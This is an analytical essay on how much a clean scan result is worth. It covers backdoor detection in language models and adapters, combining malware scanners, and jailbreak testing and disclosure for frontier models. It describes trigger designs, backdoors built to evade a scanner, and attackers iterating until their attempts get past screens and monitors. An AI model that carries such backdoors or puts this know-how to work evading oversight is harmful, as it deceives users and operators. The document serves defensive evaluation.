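In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a large programme of such tests called TrojAI, after "trojan", its word for a backdoor. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 models built for the tests, roughly half of which contained backdoors. The models ranged in size from simple networks for security tasks or games to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

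NIST led the testing and organised it in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. In a typical round, the evaluators released some labelled models so that research teams could develop their detectors, and kept two other sets hidden. They scored the detectors on one hidden set and used the other to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated attempts. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on computers cut off from the internet so that nobody could solve the cases by hand.

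The evaluators knew which models they had poisoned, so their labels were more reliable than those in most malware collections. But a "clean" model could still have a similar weakness by accident. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and somebody could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. If a detector flagged such a model, the result would count as a false alarm even if the detector had found a real flaw. The evaluators tried to limit this by building accurate models that were hard to fool, but false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

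### Examining the weights or reconstructing the trigger

Most of the detectors used one of two approaches. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model, usually with a classifier trained on other models known to be clean or poisoned. It is fast, and one team's method scanned all the models in under an hour in six of seven rounds. But it produces only a score, not a trigger that the user could try.

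Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that might have caused it. This takes much more computing power and generally assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. But it can produce evidence, since a reconstructed trigger may set off the behaviour when tested. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew larger.

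The programme eventually scored detectors mainly by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the highest AUC that the final report lists for each approach in six rounds. The teams may not all have used the same models within a round, so small differences mean little.

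| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Street-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a simple game, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware classifiers, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

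Neither approach was always better, and both did poorly on the network traffic classifiers. Results also depended on the team's skill. In an August 2020 image round, three teams using trigger inversion scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.71. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a scanner uses trigger inversion, or that it did well on another kind of model.

The evaluators ran detectors from three rounds of image classification on models from the other rounds. Many that did well in their own round did badly elsewhere, though some teams' later detectors did better on other rounds' models. Accuracy also depended on details of how a model was trained, such as the number of passes through the training data. The accountant would rarely know these details about a downloaded model.

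Weight analysis also tended to work less well on larger models, probably because a backdoor makes up a smaller part of a larger model. Reese and colleagues caution that other things changed with size too, but the trend is still a bad sign for scanning language models, which were the largest in the programme.

### Six poisoned models out of six

In TrojAI's first round on large language models, in April 2024, four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the hidden set contained 12 versions of Llama 2, six poisoned and six clean. The final report gives the same hidden set but lists 12 training models, while NIST lists two.

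Six poisoned and six clean models make 36 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order would have lowered the AUC to 0.97, so the perfect scores are not due to rounding. A random ordering would be perfect only once in 924 attempts on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation too. Teams could submit more than once, but BAIT, one of the perfect detectors, also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without any tuning. These detectors could clearly recognise the kind of backdoor in the round.

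The test gives much less information about how often the detectors would miss a backdoor. Suppose a detector flagged all six poisoned models. If b is its miss rate, solving (1 − b)^6 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 39%. (The 3/n rule is too rough for so few models.) Suppose also that 1% of models had backdoors and the detector raised no false alarms. A model that passed would then have about a 1 in 250 chance of containing a backdoor if the miss rate were 39%, but only about a 1 in 4,950 chance if it were 2%. Flagging all six poisoned models is compatible with either miss rate. If the detector raised no false alarms on six clean models, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate would also be about 39%.

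Even saying that a detector caught all six requires a threshold, and the AUC doesn't provide one. Suppose the clean models scored between 0.05 and 0.20 and the poisoned ones between 0.30 and 0.45. The ranking would be perfect, but an operator who flagged only scores above 0.5 would miss every backdoor. A threshold of 0.25 would have produced no errors, but the evaluators could work that out only because they knew which models were poisoned. The accountant has a single model that scores, say, 0.27, and no labelled models to compare it with. Scores may also be generally higher for one family of language models than for another, so the ranking could be perfect within each family even though no single threshold worked for both.

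TrojAI also recorded cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a detector gives to the correct label. Two of the detectors that ranked the models perfectly scored 0.28 and 0.32, which means they gave the correct label a probability of only about 73% to 76% on average (a geometric mean). Answering "50%" every time would score 0.69.

A better test would fix the threshold before applying it to many new models. BAIT's developers set a threshold and evaluated the detector on 125 language models, about half of them poisoned. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. That is more convincing than a result from 12 models, although the developers had prepared most of the 125 themselves, both clean and poisoned.

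### When the backdoors changed

The April round included a poisoned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried the four perfect detectors on a set of leftover models whose triggers were less reliable. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it was roughly as good as guessing. The 39% limit does not apply to these models, because it describes only backdoors like those in the round. But less reliable backdoors are not always harder to find. In an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, less reliable triggers lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

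The next detection round for language models, in October 2024, had 136 hidden instruction-following models, and the scanners' AUCs were below 0.6. The backdoors in April had probably been unusually easy to find. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response, and a poisoned model would often complete the trigger when given its first word. The evaluators then moved to backdoors that changed the content of a reply without fixing its exact words. The April results alone would have given a very misleading impression of how well scanners could check language models.

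Reese and colleagues conclude that finding backdoors in large language models is still an unsolved problem, and that the older methods are obsolete for today's largest models. The October result supports the first conclusion. The second is a reasonable inference from the difficulties with smaller models, but the programme tested no model with more than 9 billion weights. It also found no sure way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance. Reese and colleagues therefore advise organisations to assess the risk of using a model even if they have tools to scan it.

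### Scanning one downloaded model

Many of TrojAI's detectors were trained on collections of labelled models, which the accountant doesn't have. Some newer scanners instead look for signs of a trigger in a single model.

Microsoft's scanner returns a ranked list of possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner missed about 12% of the backdoored models, but with so few models tested, the 95% upper limits are about 24% for the miss rate and 21% for the false-alarm rate.

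If 1% of downloaded models had backdoors of this kind, a miss rate of 12% would leave about a 1 in 810 chance that a model that passed contained one. That is a useful improvement on 1 in 100, but Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors of this kind. In a harder test on six models trained to write insecure code, where the harmful output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the method has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

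A different scanner examines only the weights and never runs the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fixed the scanning rule before designing the test triggers, which guards against the overfitting seen in TrojAI. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two small language models, the scanner's top candidate out of the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. With no failures in 14 cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 19%. These cases provide no evidence about false alarms, because all of them involved a backdoor.

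Khilar also ran adaptive tests, which are rare in this field. In eight models made to resist the scanner, part of the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights but no longer topped the overall ranking. Khilar concludes that the principle still held but none of the scanning rules worked. Users need a working rule, so for now the scanner is more useful against attackers who don't know about it.

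Even a correct warning can be hard to confirm. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts resembling a backdoor's trigger. One test model had a trigger containing the word "deployment", and the method's top group of candidates consisted of phrases about being deployed. Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* triggered another model's backdoor, and the method found a group of prompts about playing an archaic character. But none of these prompts set off either backdoor. A user who tried them would have seen normal replies and might have dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

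### Screening inputs to a suspect adapter

People often customise a language model with an adapter, a small add-on file of weights, because retraining the whole model costs much more. An adapter from a stranger can contain a backdoor even if the main model comes from a trusted company. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that monitors the adapter in use and rejects inputs that appear to set off a backdoor, but doesn't determine whether the adapter is clean.

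To set up LoRAScan, the user runs 40 harmless prompts through the model. LoRAScan records the numbers the adapter computes at each place where it connects to the model, then selects the 5% of places where those numbers vary least. For every later input, it checks those places for spikes concentrated on a few words. If the spikes exceed a threshold, it rejects the input before the model replies.

Obidov and colleagues tested 75 adapters, one for each combination of five language models, five kinds of backdoor and three harmful behaviours. Without a defence, inputs containing a trigger produced the harmful behaviour 97% of the time. The LoRAScan screen rejected 98.49% of 12,475 such inputs, while the best of three rival screens rejected 72%. LoRAScan also rejected 3.41% of 12,475 harmless inputs.

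LoRAScan rejected 3.4% of harmless inputs, far more than its threshold was meant to allow. The threshold would have rejected about 0.1% if the scores for harmless inputs had followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). For one combination of model and behaviour, the false-alarm rate reached 7.3%. The 40 calibration prompts may have been too few or too different from the test inputs, so an operator would need to measure false alarms on the inputs that its own users send.

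In ordinary use, most rejections would be false alarms because triggers are rare. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, then at the measured rates only about one rejection in 350 would be correct, and an input that passed would have about a 1 in 640,000 chance of containing a trigger. These rates could suit an operator who can tolerate refusing 3% of harmless requests, but the refusals would be annoying in a busy office.

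These rates are also less certain than they would be with 12,475 independent inputs, because many inputs shared an adapter and the whole test covered only five kinds of backdoor. Every adapter was backdoored, so the false-alarm rate could be different on adapters without backdoors. Obidov and colleagues recognise that attackers might design backdoors to evade LoRAScan, but their main tests use existing backdoors from a public benchmark.

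Other experiments suggest that noticing a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers and recognised imminent misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99. Some were trained on general examples that didn't include the trigger. These were experimental models with known backdoors, so the score may not carry over to a real attack. Such classifiers also need access to the model's internals, so a company that hosts a model can use them, but a customer who only sends prompts and reads the replies can't.

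### A clean file and clean behaviour

A malware scan of a model file, like those on Hugging Face, checks for code that could harm the computer that opens the file. It doesn't test what the model has learned.

NIST lists the weights of the six poisoned models from April 2024 as safetensors files, a format designed to store numbers without any code that runs on loading. A malware scanner that passed all six would have been correct, because the weights contained no malware, but it would have missed the backdoor in every model.

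A buyer can also check the structure of the network, which determines how the weights fit together. Reese and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward, because most models use published designs and a seller would have to justify any departure from them. But a model with a harmless file and a standard structure can still contain a backdoor in the values of its weights.

Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 news report about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run malicious code, and a 2023 demonstration in which researchers uploaded to the site a language model altered to spread fake news. A malware scan is the right tool for finding malicious code, but it can't detect a model whose only fault is that it gives false answers.

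Hugging Face's descriptions of the malware scans give no miss rates or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to judge how well the scans detect even malware. ClamAV's record on ordinary malware doesn't fill this gap, because Hugging Face says ClamAV doesn't cover attacks through pickle files. A useful test would need model files with known malicious code and harmless files that also contain code. Without the harmless files, a scanner that flagged all code would look perfect. Some antivirus engines similarly looked good on packed malware until researchers tested them on packed harmless programs.

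A more accurate malware scan still wouldn't be informative about backdoors. Suppose 50 of 10,000 models contain malicious code and 20 others contain only a backdoor. A perfect malware scan would remove the 50 and pass the remaining 9,950, including all 20 with backdoors. Passing the scan would change the chance that the accountant's model had a backdoor from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 498.

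## Measures that make a clean result worth more

A malware scan can't find a backdoor, so the accountant would learn more by running a backdoor scanner as well. Using several scanners for the same kind of harm can also be better than using one, as long as they don't all miss the same items.

### Running several scanners

*Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) measured how much combining antivirus engines improves detection. The study used 1,599 malware samples that a network of decoy computers had collected between February and August 2008. On VirusTotal, 32 engines scanned each sample daily for up to 30 days. Even the best engine failed to detect the malware in about 0.03% of its scans, and six engines failed in more than 10%.

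Bishop and colleagues dropped the six worst engines because including them would have exaggerated the benefit of adding others. They examined the possible combinations of the other 26, counting a file as detected if at least one engine flagged it.

| Engines combined | Possible combinations | Share that missed nothing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 26 | 0% |
| 2 | 325 | 25% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 52% |
| 5 | 65,780 | 87% |
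| 10 | 5,311,735 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 7,726,160 | 100% |

Pairs of engines typically missed about a tenth as many files as single engines. The 100% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because no more than 14 of the 26 engines missed the same file at any one time, so any 15 had to include one that caught it. By the 3/n rule, a combination that missed none of 1,599 files could still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.2%. That limit is probably too low, because many of the files may have been altered copies of the same program.

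All the samples also came from one kind of attack, which breaks into computers over a network. VirusTotal shares the files it receives with vendors, so the experiment may have improved detection during the month.

The study tested only malware, so it couldn't measure false alarms, which add up when one engine's flag is enough. If five engines each flagged a different 0.1% of harmless files, together they would flag 0.5%. An administrator can reduce false alarms by requiring engines to agree, but the combination will then detect less malware. When Bishop and colleagues required a majority vote, at most 5.5% of combinations missed nothing, however many engines they contained. Requiring two flags was a better compromise. About nine in ten combinations of eight engines then missed nothing, a rate that took about five engines when one flag was enough.

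Adding scanners helps less when they miss the same files. Suppose 1% of files are harmful and two scanners each miss 2% of those. If their misses were unrelated, only 0.04% of harmful files would pass both, and about 1 in 247,000 files that passed both would be harmful. But if half of each scanner's misses are files that no scanner recognises, about 1% of harmful files pass both, and about 1 in 9,800 files that pass both are harmful. Adding more scanners would hardly change that second figure. Bishop and colleagues found some files that were as hard for the ten best engines to detect as for all 32. Some products, such as Avast, AVG and Norton, use the same engine.

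An attacker who can test against every scanner removes most of the remaining benefit of using several. Scan4You sold such tests for 15 cents each. Getting a file past ten engines may well take more work than getting it past one, and some attackers may give up. But if this attacker keeps changing the file until it passes all ten, the accountant learns no more from ten clean results than from one.

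AI companies combine different kinds of check for the same reason. Two classifiers trained on the same artificial examples would probably share many blind spots. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report on FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend separate filters for messages and replies, along with monitors that read the model's reasoning and internal numbers. They think more than a year of work on such layers explains the results of the two strongest systems they tested. That is plausible, but the companies differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of layering.

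### Scanning again later

An attacker can test a file only against the scanners that exist at the time. If the accountant keeps the invoice program for a month and scans it again, the second scan may use signatures that the program's author could not have tested against. Rescanning works well for stored files such as email archives, backups and collections of AI models. If a later scan flags a file, the administrator can delete it before anyone opens it or, if someone already has, at least know which computers to check.

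The daily scans by Bishop and colleagues show what a user might gain by waiting. Each of the 26 engines caught at least 55% of the samples on every day of the month. Detection of the other samples took from a few days to several weeks, and some engines had still missed some samples after 30 days. The engines were often late on different files, so someone using several engines was exposed to a file only until the fastest vendor detected it. One engine had a shorter average delay than another but left more samples undetected at the end of the month. A company that rescans its archive might reasonably prefer the slower engine because it eventually missed fewer samples.

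Rescanning files later could make a clean result much more reassuring. In the AV-Comparatives follow-up, even the slower vendors added detection for about 90% of their misses within 100 days. If the average online miss rate of 3.2% fell by 90%, the chance that a passed file was harmful would fall from about 1 in 3,100 to about 1 in 31,000. This estimate is optimistic, because the laboratory had sent the vendors the files they missed. Rescanning does little to catch a program that nobody reports. F-Secure, for example, held samples of Flame for two years without noticing them.

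Antivirus engines sometimes stop flagging files they had correctly detected, so an administrator should keep earlier scan results and investigate any warning that disappears.

Rescanning helps less with a chatbot's replies because the user reads them immediately. If an improved classifier flags a conversation a week later, the user already has any harmful instructions it contained. The company can still ban the account, warn the authorities and correct the weakness, which may matter if the user needs several more weeks of help. Counting the conversations that only the later scan caught also gives a lower limit on the first scan's miss rate.

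All of this requires keeping the conversations. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Claude Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks and respond to them. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the policy harms Anthropic's relations with customers. A law firm, for example, might have good reasons to refuse it.

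### Limiting what attackers can learn

Operators can also make it harder for attackers to practise evading the screen. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring and access control among five current kinds of safeguard. Both can include limits on each user's requests and bans on accounts that repeatedly trigger the screen.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past a screen. With unlimited attempts, an attacker succeeds after about 1,000 on average. If the operator bans each account after ten blocked attempts, only about 1% of accounts succeed before the ban, so the attacker needs about 100 accounts. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks take much more effort than fixed ones because they need repeated searches against the live model. Limits on attempts should therefore help most against adaptive attacks, which fixed tests leave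 out.

But these limits help only if new accounts are hard to get. After Anthropic banned the biologists' platform, its operator was back within days. An attacker may also practise on a less closely watched model and then use the attacks that work on both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that limits can also stop honest testers, because looking for harmful replies breaks developers' usage policies.

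Keeping a detector secret prevents attackers from running a private copy of it, as they can with an antivirus product. They still learn the verdict, because a refusal shows them that an attempt has failed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic initially planned to hide the verdict when users asked Fable 5 for help with developing advanced language models. The model would have passed these requests to a weaker model without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the secrecy after criticism from AI developers and researchers. Hiding the verdict gives attackers less to learn from, but honest users can't complain about false alarms they don't know about. The operator would then know less about its false alarms as well as its misses.

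There is a good case for keeping working jailbreaks secret, at least for a while. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want more openness, agree that publishing a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help criminals.

The case for giving outside testers access is that the public can't judge a company's clean result if the company controls who tests its models and what the testers may publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but require testers to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid testers to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Developers also decide how severe each reported jailbreak is, and they have a reason to underrate the severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

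Some companies have no suitable channel. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so the authors have a stake in better access, but their account of the contract terms is easy to check.

One proposed compromise comes from ordinary software security, where researchers give a company a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it. Since 1988, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute has received reports of flaws, passed them to every affected company and arranged publication. Anthropic now has a similar programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and publish it once the timing is agreed.

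Companies can also give selected outsiders much more access than the public has. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. Attackers learn nothing new from this arrangement if the evaluators keep the details secure. The access makes a clean result more credible only if the evaluators are also free to publish a bad one.

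### Reporting effort and scope

Users can't judge a clean result without knowing what the testers tried. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is one attempt at an agreed method. It requires a model to resist a defined set of common jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination, when users ask for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

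Timm and colleagues describe the test in enough detail for a reader to see its limits. They collected 67 techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. Each combination had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests in a domain, then on half of 24 others. They tried those that passed both stages on all 72 requests in that domain, applying their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

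| Model | Random combinations that were universal | Expert combinations that were universal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

A pass or fail result would leave out most of this. On Gemini, an expert's combinations were about 26 times as likely to work as random ones. The details also make the zeros for Claude and GPT easier to interpret. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 1,000 random combinations puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.3%, so more than 300,000 of the possible combinations could still work. The expert's failure is a better reason for confidence, but this was only one expert with a fixed list.

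The standard excludes adaptive attacks, which the testers postponed because they cost too much to run at this scale. This is a serious omission because many defences have done well on fixed tests and badly on adaptive ones. By 3 August, about three weeks after FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that somebody had found a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Both results can be correct, and a buyer who knew the scope of FAR.AI's test would have been less surprised by the jailbreak.

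The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample of 600 replies that people had labelled, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. The judges probably do better on the strongest jailbreaks. In biology they missed a third of successes, yet ten jailbreaks still passed the threshold on an older Grok model. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted, but argue that the ranking of the models would stay the same, which is probably right because the gaps between the models are so large.

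Developers can also optimize for a published standard. They received an unredacted version of the report, and FAR.AI hopes they will fix the weaknesses it describes. If they train only against the listed techniques, their scores will improve much more than their resistance to new attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change. This should help, but it will make scores from different years harder to compare.

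### Three decisions about release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and the company complied by disabling the model for every customer. The Center for AI Safety says the order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak. The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, so outsiders can only infer what standard of evidence it used. If one narrow bypass was enough to prompt the order, the government required the model to have almost no bypasses.

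Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting its product back, objected that no company can currently meet such a standard and that applying it to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The company, the US and UK governments and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that the reported bypass had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

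But its objection to a zero-bypass standard is sound. A million independent attempts without a success would still be consistent with a true rate of three in a million. At that rate, 300 of 100 million attempts by attackers might succeed. Only a screen that refused every request could guarantee zero bypasses. The standard would also give companies a reason not to look for jailbreaks or write down the ones they found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar point about legal liability, noting that a record of known risks can later help someone prove negligence.

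Rejecting that standard doesn't show that Fable was safe to release. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic itself judged Mythos 5, the version without strict biological and cyber safeguards, too dangerous for the public. If users could easily remove Fable's safeguards, the government had a reason to step in. The decision should therefore depend on how much a jailbreak makes available, how hard it is to find and how much harm could follow. After the restriction, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that could help with these decisions.

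Anthropic argued in June that safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market, which implied a relative standard. This standard is much easier to meet than zero bypasses, and perhaps too easy. If the comparison is with the weakest model available, a new model can pass while adding to the total risk. FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, so how strict the standard is depends heavily on which model is used for comparison.

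In November Anthropic applied a stricter test to itself. It paused the general release of new frontier models because of its misuse classifiers, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by Johnson, said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Under this test, more capable models need stronger evidence of safety. If a successful jailbreak of a new model could do ten times as much harm, the screen's miss rate would have to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the expected harm the same, assuming the same number of attempts. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that risks can never be precisely zero but that good choices can make them very small.

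The pause is more convincing than a favourable test result would have been, because it delays Anthropic's own products. But Johnson's report gives no miss rate or level of attacker effort at which the pause would end. If Anthropic alone sets the standard and decides when it has met it, outsiders can't tell whether the pause ended because the screens had improved enough or because commercial pressure had become too strong.

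OpenAI has chosen to rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain frontier training runs, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

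In a safety case, a clean result is one piece of evidence among several. Suppose a company expects 10,000 serious attempts at misuse a year. If its screen misses 1% of them and monitoring stops 90% of the missed attempts in time, ten succeed. The company can then argue about whether ten is acceptable, and critics can challenge each number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes early work on estimating the remaining risk this way, taking into account how well the controls work together.

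The example's least reliable assumption is probably that monitoring stops nine in ten of the attempts that get past the screen. People skilled enough to get past the screen may also be good at avoiding the monitors. If monitoring stopped only half of these attempts, 50 would succeed instead of ten, even with the screen's miss rate still at 1%. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Evidence about an older model may therefore be a poor guide to the next one. A company that writes its own safety case also has an incentive to choose favourable assumptions.
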